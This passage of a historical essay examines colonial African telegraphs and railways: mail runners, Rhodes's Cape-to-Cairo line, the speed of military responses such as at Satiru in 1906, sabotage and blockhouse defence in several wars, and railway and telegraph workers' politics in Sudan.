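Mail in the interior still travelled on foot. A typical party had one armed man in uniform and about five porters. From 1898 a monthly service ran from Kilwa through Songea to Lake Nyasa, where a steamer took the mail to Langenburg at the lake's northern end. The schedule allowed 33 days for the journey inland and 26 for the return, which was faster because heavy parcels travelled only inland. Within two years the government moved the starting point to Dar es Salaam, and the trip inland took 30 days. An official in Langenburg who asked the capital a question would therefore wait about two months for the answer, and longer if he had just missed the post.

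The telegraph could shorten only part of such a journey. In 1898–99 Kilwa passed on 1,527 telegrams for places further west, and runners presumably carried them from there. Runners also remained in use elsewhere long after the telegraph arrived. *Human Telephone Lines* covers relay runners who carried the mail in British Southern Cameroon between 1916 and 1955.

### Rhodes's line to Cairo

Cecil Rhodes had made a fortune in diamonds and gold, and his British South Africa Company ruled what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. The company's telegraph line from the south reached Salisbury in February 1892. Rhodes then formed the African Transcontinental Telegraph Company to extend the line to Egypt. According to PK Porthcurno, he wanted to connect Britain's African territories with one another and with London, and to extend his own commercial power into East Africa. Southern Africa already had a cable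 connection up the east coast, so an overland line would mainly have added a second route and given the interior its own telegraph offices.

The best account of the route is Williams (1945), in *Engineering Wonders of the World*. Williams evidently wrote it before the First World War, since he describes German East Africa as a working colony. The company's first route towards the Zambezi was a mistake, and after going over much of it himself, Rhodes agreed with his engineers to abandon it and wrote off the money. The new route started at Umtali, in eastern Rhodesia, and crossed healthier high ground to Tete in Portuguese territory, where the telegraph was working by April 1898. Meanwhile, other crews had built the line from Tete through Nyasaland, now Malawi, to Abercorn, ten miles from the southern end of Lake Tanganyika.

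To go further north, the line had to cross either German East Africa or the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Rhodes visited Leopold and then went to Berlin, where he met Kaiser Wilhelm II for forty minutes on 11 March 1899. According to Williams, Rhodes asked for a strip of land across the German colony, wide enough for a telegraph and a railway, and the Kaiser refused. They settled on a telegraph that the company would build with German help. *A Colonial Celebrity in the New Attention Economy (2021)*, a study of the visit in the English Historical Review, dates the announcement of the deal in the German parliament to 21 March. Rhodes held no government office, and the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had indicated that he should raise the matter as a private person.

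The Manchester Guardian's London correspondent objected that a railway through German territory would lose its strategic value to Britain. The same objection applied to the telegraph, because Germany could have disconnected it in a war. In peacetime, the arrangement worked reasonably well. German officials supplied labourers, though never enough.

The builders worked in relays. *The Central African Telegraph*, an American newspaper report, puts the ratio at one white man to about 120 Africans, compared with one to fourteen on the last German section. The first relay cut a path 15 feet wide, and the second widened it to 60 feet because offices were far apart and repairs would be slow and expensive. The company had learned to do this on the earliest stretches, where it cleared a narrower strip and trees kept breaking the wire, as the Manawatu Times (1903) reported. Elephants also damaged the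 steel posts by rubbing against them. Williams describes one river crossing where 60-foot iron poles on high banks held the wire more than 90 feet above the water so that boats could pass.

*Cape to Cairo Telegraph*, a progress report in a New Zealand newspaper, says the wire ended fifty miles beyond Kasanga on Lake Tanganyika. The line later reached Ujiji, further up the eastern shore, by which time the company owned some 1,400 miles of line. It never joined the Ugandan network, about 420 miles away. Otto Hammann, a former press chief at the German Foreign Office, claimed that the scheme failed because the Ottomans would not let the line run through Constantinople. This might explain trouble connecting the line to Europe, but it cannot explain the gap between Ujiji and Uganda. The gap mattered less to colonial government than to Rhodes, since the completed part already connected the British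 posts in Nyasaland and north-eastern Rhodesia with the south.

### How far a reserve could reach

The military value of a telegraph depends on how fast troops can move once they have the news. Suppose that a central reserve must hear of a revolt and reach it within T days. If news travels m miles a day and troops travel v miles a day, the furthest revolt it can reach in time is at a distance of

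T ÷ (1/m + 1/v)

With a limit of ten days, runners covering 30 miles a day, soldiers marching 15 and trains covering 200, the results are:

| How the news travels | How the troops travel | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | On foot | 100 miles |
| Telegraph | On foot | 150 miles |
| Train | Train | 1,000 miles |
| Telegraph | Train | 2,000 miles |

The telegraph multiplies the reach by 1 + v/m, where v is the soldiers' speed and m is the speed of the messenger it replaces. It increases the reach by half when it replaces runners and the soldiers still march, and doubles it when it replaces news sent by train and the soldiers also travel by train. Adding a railway to an existing telegraph increases the reach more than thirteenfold.

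Even the smaller gain would have been useful on open ground, where troops could march from their base in any direction. Increasing their reach from 100 miles to 150 makes the area they can cover 2.25 times as large. German East Africa covered roughly 384,000 square miles. Ignoring overlaps, it would have needed at least thirteen reserves if posts sent messages by runner, and six if every post had a telegraph. This calculation does not apply to troops moved by train, which can only follow the track.

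The calculation assumes that someone reports the revolt at once, that the telegraph takes no time, and that the troops leave as soon as they hear. It also assumes that every post has a telegraph office and, in the last two rows, a railway station. If the troops need three days to prepare, every distance in the table falls by 30 per cent. The ten-day limit is arbitrary, and doubling it would double the distances.

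Few posts were beside a railway. Suppose a post is 60 miles from the track. A runner needs two days to reach the nearest station, and soldiers need four to march from the station to the post. If a train carries the news the rest of the way, the reserve can be at most 400 miles down the line to arrive in time. With a telegraph at the post, it can be 1,200 miles away. The telegraph therefore helps most when the railway covers most of the route but the post is away from the track.

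Troops did not always leave as soon as news arrived by telegraph. On 2 January 1906 the government of Northern Nigeria received a telegram reporting that the Tiv, whom the British called Munshi, had taken the trading town of Abinsi on the river Benue. It telegraphed orders to Lokoja, and 100 infantry left by river on the 4th and reached Abinsi on the 9th, seven days after the news. According to its commander's report in the Gazette, the main force left Lokoja on the 21st and arrived on the 29th. It had spent about eighteen days assembling. Ten days was a realistic limit for a small detachment, but the main force of 600, with nearly 900 hired carriers, took almost four weeks.

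### Satiru, 1906

The Abinsi expedition was still in the field when a more dangerous revolt began near Sokoto, in the far north-west of the colony. Sokoto had been the capital of a Muslim empire, the Sokoto Caliphate, until the British conquered it in 1903. The rebels gathered at Satiru, a village about 14 miles from the city. They expected the coming of a Mahdi, a divinely guided leader, and opposed the British and the Sultan of Sokoto, who cooperated with the British. On 14 February 1906 the rebels defeated a company of mounted infantry and killed three British officers and 25 African soldiers.

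Sir Frederick Lugard, the High Commissioner, described the response in despatches that The London Gazette (1907) printed. He had been pressing for a telegraph to Sokoto for months, so he had reason to make the most of its success. The wire had reached Ambrusa, 115 miles from Sokoto by the route the messengers took. Riders changed horses in the villages along the way, and the news reached Lugard at Zungeru, his headquarters, late on 15 February, within 36 hours of the defeat. Reports by Lugard and by Major Goodwin, who led the relief force, give this timetable in the Gazette:

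| Date | Event | Days after the defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | News reaches Zungeru | 1 |
| 16 February | 75 soldiers leave Zungeru; Lugard calls for 100 from Lokoja | 2 |
| 21 February | Goodwin leaves Kontagora with about 150 men | 7 |
| 1 March | Goodwin reaches Sokoto | 15 |
| 4 March | 200 mounted infantry arrive from Kano | 18 |
| 8 March | The troops from Lokoja arrive | 22 |
| 10 March | The combined force attacks Satiru | 24 |

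Zungeru was about 250 miles from Sokoto, a journey of more than eight days for a runner covering 30 miles a day. Riders had carried the news the first 115 miles at 77 miles a day or better, and at that pace they could have reached Zungeru in a little over three days. The telegraph therefore saved nearly a week over a runner but only about two days over the riders. It saved the Lokoja troops more time, because they also received their orders by telegraph, embarked the same evening and reached Zungeru three days later.

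Goodwin's men marched the 214 miles from Kontagora in about eight and a half days, averaging 25 miles a day, much faster than the 15 assumed above. They left most of their loads behind, and villages along the road fed them. Even so, nobody from Zungeru reached Sokoto within ten days. Lugard could normally assemble a striking force of about 500 men, but that force was away with the Abinsi expedition, more than 300 miles from Zungeru in another direction. He recalled it by telegraph on 23 February, too late to take part.

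In the meantime, nearby forces protected Sokoto. The Sultan's horsemen gathered to defend the fort, and a small infantry detachment came from Jega, 90 miles away, with 150 more local riders. The rebels raided villages but did not attack the fort. Lugard took the chiefs' help as a sign of the people's loyalty. Hogendorn and Lovejoy (1979), in *Revolutionary Mahdism and Resistance to Early Colonial Rule in Northern Nigeria*, are less sure. The Sultan's levies marched on Satiru on 17 February but refused to attack. One cleric complained that the British had imposed new taxes and now wanted people to fight their wars. But the ruling families supported the government, and without them the garrison would have been in far greater danger before Goodwin arrived.

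The telegraph also failed during the revolt, when the staff at Ambrusa abandoned their station soon after sending the first messages. Lugard says he heard nothing more for about ten days, but it was probably closer to eight, since The Spectator (1906) cites a telegram of 23 February in which he passed on news that the garrison was safe. During that time he had to decide how many troops to move without knowing whether the revolt was spreading.

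The British had not received any warning from the French either. Hogendorn and Lovejoy date the first attack in neighbouring French territory to 8 December 1905, and one of the leaders of that rising escaped to Satiru in January. The British in Sokoto knew nothing about it. A telegraph could have brought the news quickly, but only if someone recognised that it mattered to the neighbouring colony and sent it.

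On 10 March more than 500 soldiers with rifles and machine guns attacked Satiru. Their fire killed about 2,000 people, according to Hogendorn and Lovejoy, and the Sultan's cavalry then cut down many of those who fled. The levies took some 3,000 women and children into servitude. Goodwin had been confident of winning with the men he had on 1 March, but he waited to make the defeat complete. The telegraph helped the government gather a larger force sooner, but the British would probably have kept Sokoto without it.

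### The capital and its district officers

The telegraph could bring a district officer orders as well as help. Wilhelm Methner, who served at Moshi in German East Africa in 1906 and 1907, wrote in his memoirs that giraffe damage to the telegraph line had its good side, because it hampered the central government's interference in district affairs. He was probably half joking, and he published the book three decades later, but the joke depends on officials recognising the complaint. Larson also mentions an awkward day at Lindi in May 1895, when the president of the German Colonial Society arrived unannounced on the coastal steamer. The telegraph had not reached the town, so nobody in Dar es Salaam could warn the local officials.

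The Abinsi expedition provides stronger evidence, though it concerns London's control over a colony and its army. The troops were due to march at daybreak on 1 February 1906. The night before, a telegram arrived with an order from the Secretary of State for the Colonies to do no more than protect shipping on the Benue until further notice. On 9 February another telegram allowed them to punish the people who had attacked Abinsi and any who had joined them. A letter from London would have taken weeks, and the expedition might well have been over before it arrived.

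These orders limited the campaign, but officers in the field decided how to apply them. They destroyed every town where they found what they considered proof of involvement in the attack, such as stolen goods or captives. Although the Secretary of State could forbid a general war against the Tiv, he could not check from London whether a bag of salt in a particular village had come from the looted store.

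Nobody consulted the capital before the fatal encounter at Satiru. H. R. Preston-Hillary, the acting Resident (the senior British official) in Sokoto, rode out with the mounted infantry because he thought he could settle the matter by talking. The nearest telegraph office was more than a day's ride away, but he might not have asked for permission even if Sokoto had had one, because he expected a peaceful meeting. At posts like Langenburg, where an answer took two months, officials had to make most decisions themselves.

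London also depended on its officers for the information behind its orders. Lugard's telegram of 16 February about the defeat did not reach the Colonial Office until the 20th, and Churchill did not explain the delay to the House of Commons. Lugard relied in turn on telegrams from Major Burdon, the Resident at Sokoto, and a later telegram to London repeated Burdon's assurances that the garrison was safe and the chiefs were cooperating. Churchill then told the Commons that, so far as the Secretary of State could judge, an ordinary punitive expedition would not necessarily be required (Hansard, 1906).

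## Attacks on the lines, and the cost of guarding and repairing them

A few people with axes could break an unguarded stretch of telegraph line or railway, and most of a line hundreds of miles long was unguarded. Opponents of colonial rule did this often, as the Nandi raids in the Nyando Valley show. But cutting a line seldom ended a government's control of the country around it. An attack did lasting harm only if the attackers stayed and kept repair crews away, or if the government had no other route for its troops and messages.

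### The wire along the East African coast

The German coastal telegraph began working at Kilwa on 21 February 1894. About six months later Hassan bin Omari Makunganya, a Yao warlord from the country behind the port, attacked it. According to Larson, Hassan's men uprooted poles, smashed insulators and cut the wire in many places along the 20 km north of the town. On 7 September a large force attacked the German fort at Kilwa, but the garrison beat it off after a fierce battle.

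The fort had lost its fastest connection with Dar es Salaam when it might have needed help, but it held out alone, and ships could still reach the port. The Schutztruppe then took more than a year to launch a campaign against Makunganya. The delay came from a shortage of soldiers, so a working telegraph would not have shortened it. The Schutztruppe captured him in November 1895, and the Germans executed him at Kilwa with fifteen others. They also condemned four prominent Indian traders to death, then commuted the sentences and deported the men in chains to Aden. Afterwards a detachment marched from Lindi to Dar es Salaam to impress on local leaders that they must not touch the telegraph.

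Ten years later people in the same region tore the line down again. The Maji Maji War, named after a water medicine that was supposed to protect fighters from bullets, began in the Matumbi Hills near Kilwa in July 1905. It had no central leader for the Germans to capture, as they had captured Makunganya.

Two telegraph technicians reached Kilwa on 4 August. One went north with a military escort, found the usual cut wires and uprooted poles, and restored the connection to Dar es Salaam by the 7th. A technician then stayed at Samanga, a temporary army post opposite the hills, inspecting the line every day and relaying messages to and from the troops in the field. A heliograph connected the post with the hills. Rebels attacked this stretch for months, but the army reinforced Samanga and kept the line open.

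The other technician went south and repaired a section about as long as the one from Kilwa to Samanga. Officials soon realised that protecting the whole line to Lindi would take six times as many troops as they were using north of Kilwa. They gave up the southern line and used the soldiers to attack the rebels instead. The line was out of use from 27 August 1905 to 26 June 1906. The Germans held both Kilwa and Lindi throughout, and a government steamer carried messages between them. The ports are only about 100 miles apart by sea, so a message might take a day rather than a few minutes.

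When crews returned to the southern line in May and June 1906, they found 14 damaged sections, the longest 50 km. The rebels had uprooted 459 poles, and the damage shocked the technicians. Many poles must still have been standing, though, because at the northern line's spacing of 12 poles per kilometre, the 50 km section alone would have had about 600. The crews found 359 of the missing poles fairly quickly, and bush fires later uncovered others in the grass. People had made weapons from some of the metal fittings, but they could not rework the hollow steel poles, so the government got most of its expensive material back.

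Skilled workers were harder to replace. The crew that was about to put up the steel tower at the Pangani crossing had to leave for the south. The engineers who finished the tower in February 1906 needed police and prisoners as extra workers.

### Why the rebels chose the wire

German officials had lectured people about the telegraph since before construction began and had repeatedly declared that nobody was allowed to touch it. Larson suggests that this drew attention to the line. Rebels would have needed to know only that the government thought it essential, even if they did not know what it did. Larson offers this as speculation, since no one recorded the attackers' reasons at the time.

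The idea is plausible, but some rebels probably knew well what a telegraph was for. Africans had been operating the telegraph at Kilwa for several years and patrolling the line. The governor, Götzen, suggested in his 1909 book on the war that rebels had sometimes used the telephone to plan the rising, though he may have been making excuses for being taken by surprise.

In 1967 the historian Gilbert Gwassa interviewed people in the Matumbi area, who remembered special messengers carrying intelligence for the rebels. They called these reports *simu za midomo*, or "mouth telegrams". The messengers gave the rebels a network that the Germans could not cut. Larson thinks they were a local imitation of the German system. The name is certainly a comparison with the telegraph, and coastal people were using a form of the word *simu* for it before the war. But East Africans used runners to carry news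 long before the Germans came, so the name is better evidence of how people thought about the messengers than of where the practice came from.

### The Rhodesian risings of 1896 and 1897

In Rhodesia, some people cut the telegraph to take the wire, which they made into bangles and snares for game, according to PK Porthcurno. The British South Africa Company demanded cattle from a chief named Gomala as a fine for repeated cuts. He said the animals belonged to Lobengula, the Ndebele king, and then told Lobengula that the British had stolen them. Lobengula sent soldiers to punish the Shona responsible, and the company treated this as an invasion and conquered his kingdom in 1893 and 1894. PK Porthcurno calls the thefts a pretext, and the company probably wanted the war anyway.

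The Ndebele rose against the company in March 1896, and many Shona communities followed in June. Much of the company's police force was missing because Leander Starr Jameson had led it on a failed raid into the Transvaal at the end of 1895. Zimfieldguide's *William Irwin, a casualty of the assault on Kunzwi's kraal, Mashonaland* treats the loss of these men as an important reason for the Ndebele rising.

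At Mazoe, north of Salisbury, settlers took refuge in a laager, or defended camp, by the Alice Mine. The telegraph office was a hut outside the laager. J. L. Blakiston, a telegraph mechanic who could not send Morse, offered to go there if the operator, T. G. Routledge, came too. They reached the hut with one horse and telegraphed Salisbury that they were surrounded and that this was their only chance. Both men died on the way back. Shona History (2009) puts the hut about 500 yards from the laager, but the coordinates in Zimfieldguide's *The June 1896 Mazoe Patrol skirmish with detailed accounts from those besieged* put it about a mile and three-quarters away.

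McAdam's *Pat Judson* records that Dan Judson, the company's chief telegraph inspector, led the first rescue party out of Salisbury on 18 June, and that Captain R. C. Nesbitt followed with reinforcements the next day. The mine was 27 miles from the town. Three men died and five were wounded on the journey back, according to Rhodesian Heritage's *75th Anniversary of the Mazoe Patrol Brochure* (2010), which celebrates the rescuers. Without the telegraph, someone would have had to ride through the attackers to fetch help, but the operator and the mechanic who had gone with him were killed as a result of sending the message.

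Rebels also cut the telegraph wire between Salisbury and Umtali, on the way to the Portuguese port of Beira, the Hastings Standard's *South African Affairs* reported that July. Another press report, *Africa*, said that 2,000 labourers had deserted the Beira railway works and that the company feared they had joined the rising. They may equally have gone home to avoid it.

Nobody cut Bulawayo's telegraph line south to Kimberley and Cape Town. Europeans at the time said that the Ndebele were terrified of it. While the line was being built, Lobengula had announced, apparently to stop thefts, that anyone who passed under the wire would die. Settlers also heard that the Ndebele had left the road south open so that the Europeans could leave. This seems more likely to me than fear, since people elsewhere were making bangles from the wire, but the evidence for either explanation is thin.

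The company could therefore still call for troops by telegraph and bring them in by more than one route. A column under Captain White marched from Bulawayo to relieve Fort Charter in 12 days, fighting rebels along the way. The Cape government offered to send another corps, and the company had it go by sea to Beira. The Manawatu Herald's *Africa* reports both movements.

Food was a worse problem than messages. Rinderpest, a cattle plague, had arrived in February 1896 and killed most of the oxen that pulled wagons up from the railhead at Mafeking, nearly 500 miles from Bulawayo, so traffic almost stopped. The cost of feeding troops through another season was one reason that Cecil Rhodes began talks with Ndebele leaders in the Matopo Hills in August. The company hurried the railway north, and Ball's *Railways at War* dates its arrival at Bulawayo to 1897. By then the Ndebele had been at peace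 for about a year, so the railway cannot have ended their rising, but its absence helps to explain why the company offered them terms.

### Repairing the railways in the South African War

The fullest records of sabotage and repair come from the South African War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain fought two republics founded by the Boers, white farmers mostly of Dutch descent. The Boers had modern rifles, horses and plenty of dynamite. When the British army took Pretoria in June 1900, it depended on railways that ran hundreds of miles back to the coast through country it had barely occupied.

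Girouard, who had planned the Sudan line, was in charge of the railways. He admitted that the retreating Boers had already blown up so many bridges in the Orange Free State that his construction train could not keep up with the army (quoted in Zurnamer, *The state of the Railways in South Africa during the Anglo-Boer War*, 1986). According to Edwin Pratt's 1915 history of railways in war, more than 200 bridges were wholly or partly destroyed during the Anglo-Boer War.

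Before rebuilding a bridge, the engineers usually laid a temporary track around it that crossed the river on a low bridge made of sleepers and rails. These detours had sharp curves and steep approaches, and floods could wash them away, but they let trains run while other crews worked on the permanent bridge. Before he left England, Girouard had ordered enough girders and timber to rebuild every railway bridge in the Orange Free State. At one point he also had 300 miles of new rails in stock.

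Between 6 June and 15 November 1900, Boer forces damaged the military railways 115 times, or about five times a week. Crews repaired most of the small breaks quickly. The Hawke's Bay Herald's *More Attacks on Railways* (1900) reports that in early September they reopened the line at Honingspruit by ten in the morning and the lines near Heidelberg and Krugersdorp by noon.

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of repair mattered. If breaks happen at random, n times a day on average, and each takes r days to repair, the chance that the whole system is open at a given moment is

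e^(−nr)

where e is about 2.718. The 115 attacks in 163 days make n about 0.7:

| Time to repair each break | Chance that the whole system is open |
|---|---|
| Half a day | 70% |
| 1 day | 49% |
| 2 days | 24% |
| 5 days | 3% |

A single route would have been open more of the time than the whole system. With a tenth of the attacks, it would have been open 97 per cent of the time if repairs took half a day and 70 per cent if they took five days. The formula also implies that longer lines were more vulnerable. If attacks are equally likely on every mile, doubling a line's length doubles n, and the line is open 49 per cent of the time instead of 70. Real attacks were not random, since Boer commanders sometimes struck several places on the same night, but the stocks of rails and girders clearly did much to keep the army fed.

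A second route also made supply less vulnerable to breaks in the line. If two routes are each open 70 per cent of the time and their breaks are unrelated, at least one is open 91 per cent of the time. After the British armies from the Cape and Natal met at Heidelberg, most of the troops' stores came through Natal, so the army no longer relied mainly on the long line from the Cape.

Pratt concludes that the attacks did not materially affect railway operations, except that trains had to stop running after dark. This is a large exception, because stopping at night removed about half the hours in which a single track could carry traffic.

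### The blockhouse lines

At first the British tried to protect the railways with trenches, mounted patrols and reprisals. Aitken (1999), in *The British defence of the Pretoria–Delagoa Bay Railway*, describes these efforts on the line east from Pretoria towards the Portuguese port of Delagoa Bay, now Maputo. On 1 October 1900 Boers derailed a train carrying 300 soldiers at Pan and killed 23 of them. Three more attacks followed in the next eight days. In November British columns burned farms that the raiders used and destroyed mills and houses at Witpoort and Dullstroom. The attacks became more frequent and destructive, and on 7 January 1901 the Boers attacked five stations at once.

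Armoured trains were of little use at first. Local commanders sent them out without telling the traffic staff. One officer had a train escort a herd of cattle to Pretoria at the cattle's pace, which blocked the whole Delagoa Bay line. Girouard complained that the trains caused more interruptions than the enemy did. They became useful after the army put a single officer in charge of them.

From January 1901 the army built blockhouses, small forts with loopholes for rifles. The stone ones guarded important bridges and stations but were slow to build. One on the Breede River took over five months, although the contract allowed six weeks (Tomlinson, *Britain's Last Castles*, 1997). In March Major Rice of the Royal Engineers designed a much cheaper type from two cylinders of corrugated iron, one inside the other, with shingle filling the gap. It could stop a rifle bullet but not a shell, which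 was enough because the Boers had lost most of their artillery.

On the Delagoa Bay line, the blockhouses were about a mile and a half apart at first and as little as 400 yards apart by the end. Barbed wire ran between them, with tin cans that rattled when anyone touched it, and the garrisons fired rockets to call an armoured train. On 27 June 1901, General Ben Viljoen tried to cross the line with 600 men and their wagons. They attacked two blockhouses about 1,000 yards apart, but an armoured train with a searchlight arrived and scattered them.

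Aitken says that attacks on this line had virtually ceased by the beginning of July. Zurnamer writes that the Boers were still busy attacking the railways when peace came in May 1902. Both could be right, because Zurnamer is describing the whole country. The blockhouses protected the lines that had them, but some of the attackers went elsewhere. Captain Hindon, the best-known train wrecker on the Delagoa Bay line, decided that it was too well defended and moved to the northern Transvaal. In August he destroyed a train at Waterval, about 30 km from Pretoria. As raids spread in the Cape, the army had to guard more of the railways there too. SAHRA, the South African heritage agency, reports 135 train-wrecking incidents between December 1900 and September 1901.

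### What full protection cost

The Heritage Portal's *One of the most remarkable fortification-building projects in the military history of South Africa* gives the army's count of its posts on 12 May 1902 and estimates the average garrison of each type. Multiplying the two gives the number of soldiers:

| Type of post | Number | Average garrison | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone blockhouse | 441 | 20 | 8,820 |
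| Corrugated iron blockhouse | 6,883 | 7 | 48,181 |
| Fieldworks | 555 | 5 | 2,775 |
| Total | 7,879 | | 59,776 |

About 25,000 black and coloured guards also served at the iron blockhouses. These totals are approximate. Tomlinson found 58 stone blockhouses in the Orange River Colony in the army's summary, but 51 in the district engineer's list a month later. He also found that garrisons of the standard stone type ranged from seven to forty men. A lower estimate for the whole system is 50,000 soldiers and 16,000 Africans. The lines covered about 3,700 miles, some of them across open country away from the railways, so they needed between 18 and 23 people a mile.

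Building the posts cost about £1 million, or £270 a mile, far less than the £9,100 a mile that Britain had spent on the Uganda Railway. But the garrisons were a continuing expense. At a private's basic pay of a shilling a day, 60,000 soldiers would have earned £1 million in eleven months, not counting the cost of their food and equipment.

Few colonial governments had enough soldiers to do this. At the same density, the 580 miles of the Uganda Railway would have needed 10,000 to 13,000 guards, whereas the Uganda government's whole army in the late 1890s had about 2,000 men. The German coastal telegraph would have needed some 9,000 to 11,000, and the Schutztruppe had fewer than 3,000. Neither government faced raiders as well armed as the Boers, so fewer guards might have been enough. Even so, a colony that tried to protect every mile would have used its whole army as guards, leaving no troops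 to send along the line. Kitchener had avoided much of the need for guards in 1897 by choosing a desert route where raiders could find little water.

### When the attackers held the break

Spare rails are no use while the enemy holds the track. In the first months of the South African War, the Boers occupied northern Natal and besieged Ladysmith, and the colony's railway was without about 40 per cent of its mileage for nearly six months. The engineers could restore the line only after General Buller's army had fought its way through.

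The Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, made similar attacks on a smaller scale. The colony's main railway ran 237 miles from Swakopmund, on the coast, to Windhoek, the capital, and had opened only in 1902. On 12 January 1904 Herero fighters under Samuel Maharero attacked settlers and German posts around Okahandja, on the line north of Windhoek. They cut the telegraph, damaged the track and wrecked the railway bridge at Osona. The attack was well timed, because Governor Leutwein and many of his troops were far to the south, fighting another revolt.

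The Herero besieged Okahandja for about two weeks, and repair crews could not have restored the through line while they were there. But the Herero did not hold Swakopmund. A party from the gunboat *Habicht* landed on 18 January and began to secure and repair the railway from the coast. Meanwhile, a company under Captain Franke marched up from the south, reached Windhoek on the 19th and relieved Okahandja on the 27th. The Germans could approach the break from both ends, and the Herero could not stop reinforcements from arriving by sea.

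Trains then carried the new troops and their supplies inland, but the Herero had gathered with their cattle near the Waterberg, about a hundred miles from the railway, and ox-wagons had to cover the rest of the way. The Germans did not attack there until August. Afterwards General Lothar von Trotha's troops drove the survivors into the desert and kept them from the wells, and in October he ordered his men to shoot any Herero man found within the colony's borders. Most of the Herero people died in the war, in the desert or in the prison camps that followed. The trains had been running again for months by October, so protecting the railway cannot explain Trotha's order.

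## The people who ran the lines and their power to stop them

Railway and telegraph workers could stop a line by staying at home, while rebels had to reach it, break it and keep the repair crews away. Nearly all of these workers were colonial subjects, so a government that relied on trains and telegrams also relied on its subjects coming to work.

Most colonial railways had a single track, so trains going in opposite directions could pass only at stations. Before a stationmaster let a train leave, he typically telegraphed the next station to check that the line ahead was clear. Signalmen set the signals and the movable rails that guided each train onto the right track. Platelayers, the gangs who maintained the track, inspected it on foot, tightened loose fastenings and packed ballast under the sleepers. Each steam engine needed a driver, a fireman and a shed crew to clean out the fire, wash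 the boiler and repair the moving parts. Trains could not run safely for a day without drivers and station staff, though they could run for some weeks with few platelayers.

### Recruits, grades and pay

The clearest staffing figures come from French West Africa, a federation of colonies that included Senegal, the French Soudan (now Mali), Guinea, the Ivory Coast and Dahomey. Cooper (1996), in *'Our Strike'*, reports that its railways employed 478 Europeans in 1946, 1,729 Africans in permanent posts, and 15,726 "auxiliaries", whom the railway treated as temporary. There were about 37 other workers for every European.

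The permanent staff had four grades. Europeans held all the posts in the top grade and most of those in the second. The third was mixed and the lowest was essentially African. Permanent staff received housing or a housing allowance, plus a cost-of-living allowance that could add 70 percent to basic pay and was much more generous in the top grades. Auxiliary workers received neither benefit, and managers could dismiss them for minor offences. Many were highly skilled and had worked on the railway for years, but keeping them as auxiliaries made them cheaper and easier to control.

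Drivers commonly learned on the job, starting as cleaners or firemen, but clerks needed schooling first. Ali Malasi, a policeman's son from the Red Sea coast of Sudan, won one of the few places at a colonial primary school, where he learned English, and then became an agent in the Post and Telegraph Department. In 1924 the government of Sudan employed about 1,800 Egyptians and 1,500 Sudanese in clerical jobs, according to Vezzadini's *Transnationalism from Below after the First World War*. Many of the workers on the Sudan railway were soldiers. Kitchener's old Railway Battalion, which was mostly Egyptian by 1919, worked under military supervision.

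Governments could bring in a few hundred Europeans in an emergency but could not staff a whole railway with them. Europeans expected higher pay, housing and passage home, and in many places they often fell ill. They also had to learn the local line and its engines. The railways therefore trained Africans in growing numbers, which reduced the wage bill but gave more of the essential work to people governments did not fully trust.

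### The White Flag League and the telegraph

Britain and Egypt had ruled Sudan jointly since 1899, with Britain holding most of the power. In 1924 a Sudanese movement called the White Flag League demanded an end to British control and union with Egypt. Officials dismissed its members as "low" government clerks, according to Vezzadini's book *Lost Nationalism* (2015). Several activists worked in communications. Malasi became one of the League's main figures in Port Sudan, and Abayazid al-Shallali, another activist, was a railway telegraph operator at Atbara.

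Their jobs gave them access to news that few other Sudanese could get. Malasi recalled that Reuters bulletins arrived three times a day during the First World War, and that he and his colleagues read them and discussed the fighting. Al-Shallali later received the bulletins at Atbara and sent them on to El Obeid and Wad Medani. The activists followed the Egyptian revolution of 1919 and the debate about national self-determination at the end of the war, although most had never left Sudan.

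On 15 May 1924 the League's five founders telegraphed a protest to the parliaments of Egypt and Britain. British officials had been collecting petitions of loyalty from Sudanese notables, and the founders objected that these men had no right to speak for the country. Until August the League's members sent telegrams almost every day to politicians, officials and newspapers in Cairo and London. Vezzadini has found 53 of them, and there were probably more. The government owned Sudan's public telegraph, so the League almost certainly sent its protests over government wires.

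The League used the telegraph openly, as any customer could. Members signed their telegrams with their real names because they wanted to show that protest was lawful and hoped that opinion abroad would restrain the British. After the police beat or arrested demonstrators, the League sent a telegram describing what had happened. The police could also see from the signatures whom to arrest, and by the end of July most of the members were in prison. Inside Sudan the League spread through travelling agents, personal contacts and a coded language. There is no good evidence that telegraph clerks delayed government messages or ran a hidden network for the League, though I would not rule out secret help from them.

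### The Railway Battalion at Atbara

The railway had its headquarters at Atbara, where workers had gone on strike in 1919 in support of the Egyptian revolution. In August 1924 a demonstration began at the station when a train stopped there carrying Salih Abd al-Qadir, a founder of the League whom the authorities had arrested in Port Sudan.

The Spectator (1924) reported that the Railway Battalion demonstrated that weekend and destroyed a good deal of property. On Monday 11 August the men went back to barracks, then tried to break out. The Sudan Mounted Rifles, apparently acting without orders, shot at them, killing four and wounding sixteen. Vezzadini gives the same number of dead but nineteen wounded.

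People disagreed at once about who had fired. *Unrest in the Sudan*, a press report from that week, records that the Cairo newspaper *Al-Ahram* blamed British troops and gave ten dead and nine wounded. A Reuter telegram in the *Hawera Star* said that Arab infantry had fired after a warning, and that British troops arrived later and did not shoot. The *Evening Star*'s *The Sudan* (1924) reported that Lord Allenby, Britain's High Commissioner in Egypt, formally protested when the Egyptian government also blamed the British troops. The acting commander of the army ordered an inquiry by two Egyptian officers and one British.

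Because the battalion was a military unit, the government could confine the men to barracks and treat disobedience as mutiny. But its military status also meant that the people who ran the trains lived together, belonged to the Egyptian army and had a common grievance. Britain sent another battalion from Egypt to reinforce its troops. None of the contemporary reports describes a long stoppage of trains, so Atbara is better evidence that the railway's staff were a political danger than that they could cut supplies.

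In November 1924 Egyptian nationalists killed Sir Lee Stack, the Governor-General of Sudan, in Cairo. Britain responded by forcing Egypt's battalions out of Sudan, and some Sudanese soldiers mutinied in Khartoum as the Egyptians left. The government then relied less on Egyptian staff, whom it distrusted, and more on Sudanese. But the railway still depended on colonial subjects, and a generation later Sudanese workers at Atbara led much larger strikes.

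### Strikes for recognition and pay in Sudan

Strikes were common in Sudan long before there were trade unions. Vezzadini (2017), in *'An Uphill Job Demanding Limitless Patience'*, finds that officials recorded at least one a year on average, among dockers, tram drivers, cotton pickers and others. The officials dealt with each strike locally and often blamed it on laziness. In 1946 Britain's Labour government was pressing for unions in Sudan, but the Civil Secretary, the most senior official after the Governor-General, thought them premature in a farming country.

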